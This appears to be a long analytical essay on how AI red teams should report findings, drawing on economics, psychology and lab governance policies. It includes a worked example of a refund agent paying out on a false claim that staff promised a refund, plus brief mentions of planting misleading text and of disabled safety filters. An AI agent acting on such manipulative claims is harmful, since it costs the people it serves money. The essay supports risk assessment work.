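# Should AI red teamers report worst cases or weigh the costs themselves?

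## What red teams do and what the disagreement is about

An AI red team is a group of people who attack an AI system to find out how it fails. The target may be a language model or a finished product built on one, such as a shopping assistant. Red teamers write prompts to draw out dangerous instructions or abusive text, pose as customers or administrators, plant misleading text in documents the system will read, and look for ways around the developer's safeguards. They often do this shortly before the planned release and report to whoever decides whether to go ahead with it.

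Testers and their employers can reasonably disagree about what that report should contain. A one-sided report gives only reasons for concern. In it, the red team presents its worst-case findings, the most harmful results it managed to produce, however unlikely they are in ordinary use. The decision-maker, meaning the person or body that can release, delay, fix or cancel the product and that answers for the result, then has to judge whether the problems are worth fixing. In a weighed report, the red team also sets each risk against the cost of fixing it and the value of going ahead.

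### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming is much older than AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) follows the writer Micah Zenko and traces the idea to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church established a Devil's Advocate to question the case for making someone a saint. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. By the 1960s the US military was using the name "red team" for groups that modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red team units. An army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions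 in their own side's plans, so the term covers arguing against a plan as well as attacking a system.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency brought red teaming into computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified systems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives the same history and describes the original military task as "thinking like the enemy". That role suits a one-sided report, because an officer who plays the enemy commander can leave the cost of a stronger defence to other officers.

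The term "red team" fits AI less well than it fits computer security, where a red team usually tries to gain unauthorised access to a particular target and it is fairly clear whether it succeeded. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, convened by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices (CSET, 2025). There is also no settled definition of what it means to "break" a model. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since rescinded, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this definition leaves open which risks to look for, who should take part, and how to document and manage the findings.

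Organisations approach red teaming in different ways. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its work as imitating real attacks on whole products. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) gives the main aim as coverage of all the harms a system might cause. Other teams automate their attacks and report the share that succeed. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), this makes red teaming harder to distinguish from ordinary safety benchmarks.

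Practitioners disagree too. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. Testers at outsourcing firms saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers, while those at technology companies talked more about evaluating how systems and their users respond. Some also did the defenders' work. One engineer described a team that attacks its own app each day and then identifies "where and how to fix the problems".

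*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence of how much red teaming varies. The researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some instructions set out categories of harm with criteria for each, while others never defined harm at all. The researchers then ran 22,500 automated attacks against five models, varying the instructions while keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm with fewer. So even when a red team tries to report everything it finds, without judgement, its findings depend on somebody's earlier choice about where and how to look.

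The international standards bodies ISO and IEC may provide a common definition of AI red teaming. In April 2025 they registered a joint project meant to supply terminology and methods, but the document is still in preparation.

### The claim about large and small organisations

The claim that frames the dispute comes from an online discussion of a podcast interview. In Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from February 2023, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Some readers of a transcript complained that he was needlessly disheartening, and one commenter replied with a comparison to the software industry.

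The commenter argued that people who do red teaming, auditing or quality assurance in a large organisation should be as paranoid as they can. They can take this approach because they believe colleagues elsewhere have the job of weighing their advice against the level of risk that the budget or regulations imply. In a small organisation, the same people do some of the weighing themselves, because it is not obvious that anyone else will work their information sensibly into the plan, and they want colleagues to follow their recommendations in a way that makes business sense. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's gloom belonged to the large-organisation style, and added, mentioning aviation and nuclear energy, that people can also be too intolerant of risk.

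This is one person's guess, offered as a metaphor and without data. Its useful part is the condition, in which company size is a proxy for whether a competent person downstream will weigh the warning. That link needs its own test, because a company of ten may have somebody who does this well when a company of fifty thousand has nobody.

The best argument for the one-sided report is that a decision-maker can question and discount an exaggerated finding, but not one that a tester left out as too unlikely to matter or too expensive to fix. A tester who keeps wondering whether a weakness would be worth fixing is also likely to drop promising leads early. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may reduce how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. That is plausible, because engineers who expect a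 verdict on their work have a reason to be guarded. The tester is also not responsible for the budget. Majumdar and colleagues hold that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies but gain a great deal from knowing about them all, which is close to what the comment says about large organisations.

Supporters of the weighed report can reply that someone will rank the findings anyway. A manager who receives forty alarming findings, unranked, will either rank them with less knowledge of the system than the tester has or put the list aside. Majumdar and colleagues themselves call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" where no process exists to prioritise the findings and fix them. In a small firm, the tester may be the only person who can do that work. Gillespie and colleagues note that smaller companies may be unable to afford an adequate internal red team, and such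 a firm is unlikely to have a separate risk committee to read the results. Testers also can't claim to have left all judgement to others, because their results depend so much on the instructions they began with.

### Four jobs

Both sides speak of "weighing" as though it were one activity. The disagreement shrinks once the work is split into four jobs:

1. Searching for failures, which means finding out what can go wrong at all.
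2. Estimating likelihood and severity: how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses, and how bad it would be.
3. Estimating the cost and benefit of a remedy: what the organisation would give up to remove or reduce the failure, and what it would gain.
4. Deciding whether to release, delay, fix or cancel, and answering for the result.

Pessimism should guide how hard red teamers search for weaknesses. They should assume that a hole exists and that the attacker is patient, and keep testing after the first defence holds. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A tester who stops early because things look fine has therefore learned very little.

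An estimate is different because it can be too high or too low. Suppose a tester puts the probability of a failure at ten per cent when the evidence supports one per cent. A decision-maker who believes the figure will spend money in the wrong place, and one who realises it is inflated will discount the tester's next figure too, even if it is accurate. The same person can be pessimistic when searching for failures and neutral when estimating how likely they are. A doctor does this when ordering a test for a rare cancer and telling the patient that the chance of having it is one in five hundred.

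Estimating likelihood also takes evidence from outside the search, such as usage logs, fraud records or the history of similar products, because a search for worst cases produces an unrepresentative sample by design. If 12 of 400 hostile conversations succeed, then 3 per cent is the success rate of those testers under those instructions, not the chance that an ordinary conversation goes wrong. The 2026 experiments by Feffer and colleagues suggest that different instructions could have changed even that rate. CSET concludes that red teaming of language models, as practised, yields no quantifiable result about risk.

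There is also more than one kind of cost. Attack cost is the time, skill, money and access that an attacker needs to cause the failure. It affects how likely the failure is, since more people will attempt an attack that takes few resources than one that takes many. Red teamers often know the attack cost well because they have just carried out the attack themselves. They still have to correct for any advantage they had over real attackers. Feffer and colleagues observed in 2024 that some expert testers get access to versions of a model without its safety guardrails. Their list of questions for planning an exercise includes whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

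Remedy cost is what the organisation gives up to remove or reduce the failure, including delay and lost usefulness. Red teamers often do not know it. The engineers who would build the fix know part of it, the support staff who would deal with annoyed customers know another part, and perhaps only a manager knows what the organisation would lose from a month's delay. In the same list of questions, mitigation comes after the exercise, and who is in charge of it is a separate question.

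How hard a flaw is to exploit doesn't predict how hard it is to fix. A one-line prompt may exploit a tendency that only months of retraining would remove, while an attack that took an expert a week may depend on a single setting that an engineer can change in a minute. "Trivial to exploit" means only that an attacker needs few resources. A reader who takes it to mean "trivial to fix" or "urgent" is assuming something the tester may not know.

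### A refund agent, job by job

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent, a language model connected to the payment system, that can issue refunds of up to £200 without human approval. A red teamer spends an afternoon testing it and finds that it pays any customer who writes that a parcel arrived broken and that a member of staff has already promised the money. The attack cost is ten minutes and one customer account, with no technical skill needed. The red teamer then looks for the worst case, as a red teamer should, and finds that a script could repeat the attack from thousands of accounts, for the full £200 each time.

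For the second job, the red teamer has to ask the fraud department, which estimates from its records that the shop receives about 250 dishonest claims a month. If the trick works for 40 per cent of them, at an average of £80, the shop loses 250 × 0.4 × £80 = £8,000 a month. If an organised group made 5,000 attempts in a month, each for the £200 limit, the loss would be 5,000 × 0.4 × £200 = £400,000. The harm may also go beyond refunds. Gillespie and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to answer in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer support chatbot, so the shop should not assume that it can disown what its agent promises.

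The third job also needs figures from other departments. Say the shop pays 6,000 honest refunds a month. Having staff approve each one by hand, at five minutes apiece and £30 an hour, would take 500 hours and cost £15,000 a month, and honest customers would wait longer for their money. An automatic check against delivery records would take an engineer two weeks to build. A rule that halts all refunds once the day's total reaches twice the usual amount would cost almost nothing, but after a big sale it would block honest customers too.

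If *p* is the chance of an organised attack in a given month, the expected monthly loss is (1 − *p*) × £8,000 + *p* × £400,000. Assuming approval by hand stops every false claim, it pays for itself only if that loss is more than £15,000, which requires *p* to be above roughly 1.8 per cent. The head of customer service, who answers for the loss, might well choose the automatic halt today and the delivery check next month, and accept the small thefts in between.

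The red teamer's afternoon of searching doesn't show whether *p* is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. If the red teamer estimated *p* as pessimistically as they had searched, and wrote 5 per cent, the figure would favour approval by hand. The head of customer service would probably not notice that the red teamer had in effect made the decision.

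## When a one-sided report serves the decision-maker and when it misleads

The refund agent's threshold of 1.8 per cent came from comparing an expected loss with the cost of a remedy. The same comparison gives the simplest rule for deciding whether to release. Let *p* be the probability that releasing now leads to serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of delaying until engineers have fixed the problem. Releasing now costs *p* × *L* on average, and delaying costs *C* for certain. The decision-maker should therefore delay if *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* is above the threshold *C*/*L*.

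As in the refund example, testers supply evidence about *p*, while other departments supply the figure for *C*. The decision-maker decides how much loss to tolerate. A company with $150 million in the bank would not survive losing $200 million, so it may reasonably treat that loss as if it were twice as large.

The rule assumes that delay removes all the risk. If the fix would remove only half the risk, delay avoids only half of *p* × *L*, and the threshold doubles. The rule also treats release as all or nothing, although a company can often release to a few thousand users first.

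### Ten reports marked "critical"

Suppose *L* is $200 million and *C* is $3 million, so the threshold is 1.5 per cent. Over a year the red team sends the decision-maker ten reports marked "critical", each about a different release. In nine of them the true probability of serious harm is 0.5 per cent, and in one it is 5 per cent. All ten read alike. The decision-maker knows from experience how often such reports come before trouble, but has no way to tell one from another, so the best estimate for each is the average:

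(9 × 0.5% + 1 × 5%) ÷ 10 = 0.95%

That gives an expected loss of $1.9 million, which is less than the $3 million cost of delay. The decision-maker therefore ships all ten releases, including the one with an expected loss of $10 million. The red team found and reported the dangerous flaw, and the decision-maker reasonably used the only estimate available.

If the reports tell the two kinds of case apart, the decision-maker delays the dangerous release and ships the other nine.

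| What the decision-maker does | Expected cost over ten reports |
|---|---|
| Ships all ten | $19 million |
| Delays all ten | $30 million |
| Delays only the 5 per cent case | $12 million |

Delaying only the dangerous case saves the company $7 million compared with shipping everything, so it could spend anything less than $700,000 per report on telling the cases apart and still come out ahead.

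The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the tester puts eight in ten of the 5 per cent cases in the top group, along with one in ten of the milder cases. The average probability in that group is then about 2.6 per cent, which is still above the threshold, and the expected cost over ten reports is about $15.2 million. So a tester who moves a few borderline findings up to be on the safe side does limited damage. But if the tester puts more than about 31 per cent of the milder cases in the top group, the label becomes useless, because the group's average falls below 1.5 per cent and the decision-maker goes back to shipping everything.

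Uniformly alarming reports can also cause the opposite mistake. The company that counts the $200 million loss as $400 million has a threshold of 0.75 per cent. Since the ten reports still average 0.95 per cent, it delays every release, although nine were safe enough to ship even by its stricter standard.

In other cases, ungraded alarm does no harm. If the delay would cost only $100,000, the threshold is 0.05 per cent and all ten findings are well above it. If an engineer can fix a flaw in an afternoon, the report need only describe it. Grading matters when the findings fall on both sides of the threshold, which mostly happens when fixes are expensive.

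None of this requires the tester to discuss the value of the release. A report can leave out every benefit and still show that one flaw is ten times as likely to cause harm as another. The ten reports mislead because they hide a difference between risks. A tester can do this without being dishonest, for instance by making several estimates in a row slightly too cautious.

### Why an organisation might want partisans

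Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, make the best-known economic argument against employing neutral investigators, who look for reasons on both sides. They argue that two opposed partisans can gather more evidence than one neutral investigator because of how organisations pay people. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the model.

When the model is applied to an AI product, the company can withdraw the product, release it to everyone, or keep to its default plan of a limited trial. Evidence of serious danger favours withdrawal, and evidence of large benefits favours general release. If the company has both kinds of evidence, or neither, it keeps to the trial. The company can't observe how hard an investigator works, and it can't write a contract that pays for good evidence because nobody can specify in advance what that evidence will look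 like. So it can only make pay depend on the decision that follows.

Suppose each search costs an investigator $6,000 worth of effort and has a 60 per cent chance of finding something. A neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the company departs from its default plan, in either direction. An investigator who looks only for danger earns the bonus 60 per cent of the time. One who also looks for benefits earns it only when exactly one of the two searches succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time. The second search costs another $6,000 and makes the bonus less likely, so no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile. Paying a bonus for the default plan too doesn't help, because the investigator could then collect it without searching. Beniers and colleagues explain that an investigator who finds two conflicting pieces of evidence is in the same position as one who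 finds nothing.

Now suppose the company hires two partisans. One receives a bonus only if the company withdraws the product, and the other only if it releases the product to everyone. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of the time. A bonus of $25,000 is worth $6,000 on average, which just covers the effort. Both partisans therefore search, and the company gets all the evidence there is to find. If the chance of success were below 50 per cent, a large enough bonus would persuade a neutral investigator to make both searches, but this would cost the company more than paying two partisans.

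In the version that Beniers and colleagues use, the result depends on the assumptions that the partisans cannot forge or hide evidence, that each investigates a separate question, and that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from whatever they bring.

The assumption about pay fits red teams least well. If the company could pay for evidence directly, it could offer one neutral investigator $10,000 for each piece found, and both searches would cost the same on average as hiring two partisans. Companies can often pay red teamers this way, regardless of the release decision, because another engineer can rerun a successful attack to check whether it works. This weakens the original argument, but *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to contracts that pay for information, still concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue opposite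 sides.

### A red team without an equal opponent

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument supports using a pair of advocates, but not one alone. Suppose the company hires only the investigator who looks for danger and takes the findings at face value. It will withdraw the product in 60 cases out of 100. In 36 of those 60, a search for benefits would also have succeeded and the company would have kept the limited trial, but it won't know which 36. If the company instead realises that nobody looked for benefits, it may discount the danger and go ahead in some of the 24 cases where withdrawal was right.

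Most red teams in companies do face informal opponents. Product managers want to launch, and sales staff have forecasts of what a launch will earn. If the red team also made the case for release, it would repeat their work with worse data, and nobody would be left to make the case for concern. A one-sided report is therefore the right one here. It fails only if the two sides present evidence that the decision-maker can't compare, such as a revenue forecast and a shocking chatbot transcript. The red team can correct this by estimating *p* more carefully, without becoming neutral about the launch.

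A safety committee that hears only from testers also needs to hear the benefits of going ahead. If nobody else will present them, the testers' report has to include them.

Having the two sides take turns can also help. Beniers and colleagues considered a search that lasts two periods. If both sides search at the same time and the red team finds a serious danger early, the product team can no longer win a general release, so it will stop looking for evidence unless the company also rewards it for saving the limited trial. But that reward sometimes goes to people who have done nothing, so the company overpays.

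If the red team goes first, the company can base the product team's reward on what the red team found. The product team then earns its bonus by showing benefits large enough to justify keeping the trial if the red team found a serious problem, or by making the case for general release if it found nothing. Beniers and colleagues compare this to European government budgets, where ministries first ask for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Having the red team go first slows the decision, or leaves less time for searching if the deadline is fixed. That matters for AI products, because a red team that starts shortly before a planned launch leaves little time for anyone to respond to its findings.

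### Evidence that an adviser can hide

Unlike the advocates in that model, real testers can conceal what they find, if only by leaving failed attacks out of the report. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who can withhold evidence but not falsify it. The adviser wants the same result as the decision-maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. For example, a red teamer and a manager might both want to release a product only if it is safe, but the red teamer thinks it probably isn't.

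Che and Kartik found that this disagreement makes the adviser search harder for evidence. The adviser expects evidence to persuade the decision-maker, and also knows that a decision-maker who is aware of the disagreement will suspect an adviser who presents no evidence of hiding something. But the adviser does hide evidence that points the other way. When the disagreement is small, the decision-maker gains more from the extra searching than they lose from the hidden evidence, so they do better with an adviser who disagrees somewhat than with one who agrees completely.

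They also found that letting the adviser make the decision can reduce the adviser's effort, because the adviser no longer has to persuade anyone. This is a reason not to give the red team the judgement about *C*, even when its members are capable of making it.

The theory supports staffing red teams with people who suspect that the system is unsafe, and asking them to log every attempt, including the failures. If a one-sided report doesn't mention medical advice, the reader can't tell whether the testers tried 200 attacks on that subject and failed or never tried one, and the two possibilities imply quite different values of *p*. A complete log removes most of the testers' opportunity to hide evidence without weakening their motive to search for it.

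Che and Kartik distinguish a difference of opinion from a difference of preference, and the second is less useful. An adviser who only prefers a different decision has less reason to look for evidence, because he has no reason to expect that it will favour that decision. A red teamer whose employer blames testers for missed flaws, but never for needless delays, may come to prefer delay whatever the evidence shows. The employer has then created a bias that distorts the report and may prompt little extra searching.

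### Opinions that nobody can check

Some of what a red teamer knows can't go into a log. An experienced tester may have a good sense of how likely ordinary customers are to stumble on a failure, but the reader has to take that on trust. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information can pass from a sender who knows the facts to a decision-maker who doesn't, when both know that their preferences differ. They showed that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the decision-maker does better when the two have more similar preferences.

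A small example shows why exact numbers stop being informative. It uses the same kind of mathematics as *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on the theory (Dean, 2017). Let danger run from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants a level of precaution equal to the danger, and the red teamer wants 10 points more. If the decision-maker believed the red teamer's number, a red teamer who saw a danger of 40 would report 50. Once the decision-maker learned to subtract 10, the red teamer would report 60, and soon the decision-maker could no longer work out the danger from the number reported.

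Two words can still carry information. Suppose "low" means a danger below 30 and "high" means anything above it. The decision-maker responds to each word by choosing the middle of its range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A red teamer who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a precaution of 40, which is 25 points from either choice, and so doesn't mind which word to use. At any other level of danger, the honest word leads to a choice closer to the precaution the red teamer prefers. Neither person has a reason to change their behaviour. The decision-maker's typical error falls from about 29 points with no report to about 18.

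The "low" range covers 30 points and the "high" range covers 70, so an adviser who leans towards caution can be fairly precise about small dangers and only vague about large ones. This is one way "critical" could come to cover both a 0.5 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk. If the red teamer wanted only 5 extra points, the report could distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If the red teamer wanted 25 extra points or more, the report would convey no information, and the decision-maker would choose 50 whatever it contained. Dean also points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender, however close their interests are.

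The theory assumes a single message that the receiver cannot check, and a receiver who knows exactly how biased the sender is. These assumptions fit the judgement-based parts of a contractor's first report fairly well. They fit poorly when a red team has worked with the same managers for three years, because the managers can compare old warnings with what happened later. They also don't fit a reproducible attack, which the reader can check directly. The theory helps a decision-maker see which parts of a report to worry about, since a strong preference for delay can badly distort an unsupported estimate of *p* but does little damage to a finding that anyone can rerun.

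### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

Economists assume that decision-makers respond sensibly to someone whose job is to argue one side. Psychologists have tested how people respond, mostly in experiments with a devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the group's preferred plan.

Some results favour the practice. In a paper on groups that make decisions in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk summarised more than twenty years of research on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan. They reported that both techniques improve group performance compared with following expert advice without any argument. A group that follows advice this way hears no opposition, like a company without a red team.

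Roberto (2012) described an experiment in which groups worked on a mystery. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage people to think differently, and these groups did much better than the control groups. The published paper, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, explains that each person in such a task holds a critical clue that the others lack, so a group fails if its members don't share what they know.

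The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that assigned dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments comparing the two. In the first, begun in 1998, people sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation in a personal injury case, choosing among eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000. Every participant favoured an award below $150,000, and the messages they received from the other members were scripted. In some groups, one of these members argued for a high award out of apparent conviction, while in others the same member made identical arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. A third set of groups had no dissent.

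When the participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held. If the same thing happens with red teams, a manager could read a one-sided report, attribute its tone to the red team's job, and become more confident in the launch.

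Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether knowing a devil's advocate's real view would help the group. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and a dissenter who worked for the experimenters typed the same comments in every group. Some groups faced a sincere dissenter. Others faced a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position, known to disagree with it, or whose own view was unknown. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The devil's advocate who agreed with the position did no better than the other two, even though that person differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been assigned the role.

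*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result on a different measure, from an experiment with 201 employees and managers. The researchers put them in groups of three. In some groups everyone agreed at the outset, and in others one member really disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind were also told to use a devil's advocate. People tend to seek out information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did.

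Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives, to see whether they would keep putting money into a losing one. Groups did this less when their members disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

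Nemeth extends her criticism to red teaming, which she treats as a stronger form of role-play that may still lack authenticity. Her experiments only partly support this. She and her colleagues held the arguments constant to isolate the effect of sincerity, whereas companies use red teams mainly to discover things nobody knew. A manager who watches the refund agent pay out on a false claim doesn't need to know whether the tester sincerely believes in the flaw. For such findings, the mystery experiment is closer to the red team's situation, because the critic's questions helped bring out missing facts.

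Sincerity matters more when the report moves from describing a flaw to arguing how worried the reader should be. Readers know that the red team would argue much the same about any product. Nemeth's results suggest that they will discount the argument because the company assigned the red team its role, perhaps even when the red teamers mean what they say. But the experiments measured thoughts, solutions and the search for information in small groups that met briefly, and did not test whether anyone made better decisions about releasing a product. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on disagreement about strategy in real organisations had produced no consistent findings about its effects.

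The Catholic Church has tried both arrangements. It abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny, though there is no way to test this. A company can easily borrow the idea by asking its red teamers, separately from the list of worst cases, whether they personally would release the product. If people whose job is to object say they would release most products, the decision-maker has good reason to pay attention when they say they wouldn't release one.

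## How to tell whether anyone downstream will weigh the findings

A one-sided report is useful only if somebody reads it, compares the risk with the cost of a remedy, and has the power to act on the answer. A company can have a safety policy, review committees and a sign-off form without having such a person, so the organisation chart won't settle whether one exists. A tester can learn a good deal by tracing what happened to an old finding.

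### Following one finding

The best finding to trace is about a year old, serious, and expensive to fix, because engineers tend to make cheap fixes whether or not anybody has weighed the finding. Suppose a red teamer reported last year that the online shop's refund agent pays customers who falsely claim that staff promised them a refund. The red teamer can now ask five questions about that report, and should ask to see a record for each answer, because people describing the process can only say what they believe happens.

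1. **Who read it?** The answer should be a name. If that person read only a summary, the red teamer should compare it with the original, since "40 per cent of attempts succeed" can easily turn into "some susceptibility to manipulation".
2. **Who had the cost figures?** In the shop, the fraud department had some and customer service had others. If those figures never appeared in the same document or meeting as the finding, nobody compared them.
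3. **Who could have said no?** This means someone able to hold the release against the wishes of the people who want to launch. A committee that only gives advice doesn't count.
4. **Who signed the risk acceptance?** A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to go ahead despite a known residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A good one gives the reason and a condition for reopening the question, such as monthly losses above £15,000.
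5. **What changed?** The company may have fixed the flaw, delayed the launch, lowered the refund limit or left everything alone for a stated reason.

A red team with a year of records should look at all its findings, because one finding is only an anecdote. Suppose it reported 20 findings and rated five as serious, and the company made changes in response to five of the 20. If the company acted on three of the serious findings and two of the fifteen milder ones, its decisions probably depend on what the testers find, although chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 per cent of the time. If it acted on one serious finding and four milder ones, that is about what chance would produce.

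Costs complicate this comparison because a company may rightly leave a serious flaw alone when fixing it would be too expensive. Even a year with no changes may mean only that every fix would have cost more than it was worth. The recorded reasons help distinguish these cases from neglect. It also helps to ask the decision-maker, before testing starts, to write down a result that would delay the launch, since someone who can't think of one has already decided to go ahead.

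### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The AI company Anthropic answers most of these questions in its published rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. The policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

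A Risk Report must set out the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether, and if so why, the benefits justify it. The people who attack the models don't have to do this weighing. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft, and the company then asks other staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the criticism with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

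Sending the criticism along with the draft is a good rule, because objections that the drafters rejected still reach the people who decide. The public may not see them, though. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team challenged the company's *2025 pilot risk report*, and the company published the team's review. The current policy doesn't assign the challenge to a particular team or require the company to publish internal criticism.

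The approval process changes when a company justifies a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. The company may concede that AI as a whole is dangerous, but it argues that holding back its own model would achieve little while rivals offer similar ones. Anthropic's earlier rules left less room for this argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

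If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This extra scrutiny makes sense because "someone else would do it anyway" can excuse almost any release. But someone has to judge whether that argument played a major role, and under Anthropic's rules the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on interpretation. An executive who wanted to avoid a board vote could say the same decision rested on low absolute risk.

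The published reports give mixed evidence about how much anyone weighs the findings. In the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the benefits of being a frontier AI company take up about four pages. The overall risk assessment, the risk-benefit determination and the review of past decisions all start on page 91, as do the appendices, so those three sections fill at most one page together. A page can be enough if the reasoning comes earlier. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic had based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which adds a reason for doubt.

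Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more encouraging, because the company revised a judgement against its own interest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Any executive who accepted a risk believing the filters covered those exchanges was weighing the wrong risk, however carefully they did it. Someone at Anthropic evidently has the authority to halt a release, since the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models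 to improve safety*.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

On paper, the advisory group can't hold a release by itself. The committee's judgment depends on what it is told. OpenAI announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Executives who have just rejected a recommendation are unlikely to make the strongest case for it, so a tester should ask whether the committee also reads the advisory group's original wording.

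OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes sections on how the company decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable and who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) described it as an explanation of how existing practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation. The new document therefore leaves the chain from adviser to leadership to board in place. It mainly gives regulators something to compare with the company's conduct.

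A change in who prepares the evidence may matter more to testers. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team as well as the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

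Somebody has to add up the risks, whether or not the team still exists. If three subject leads each accept a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and the risks are independent, the company accepts a chance of almost 3 per cent. Each lead may be comfortable with 1 per cent even if nobody would have agreed to 3. On OpenAI's account, adding up the risks is presumably a job for Jain or the advisory group. A tester could check by asking who wrote the last assessment that covered all three subjects.

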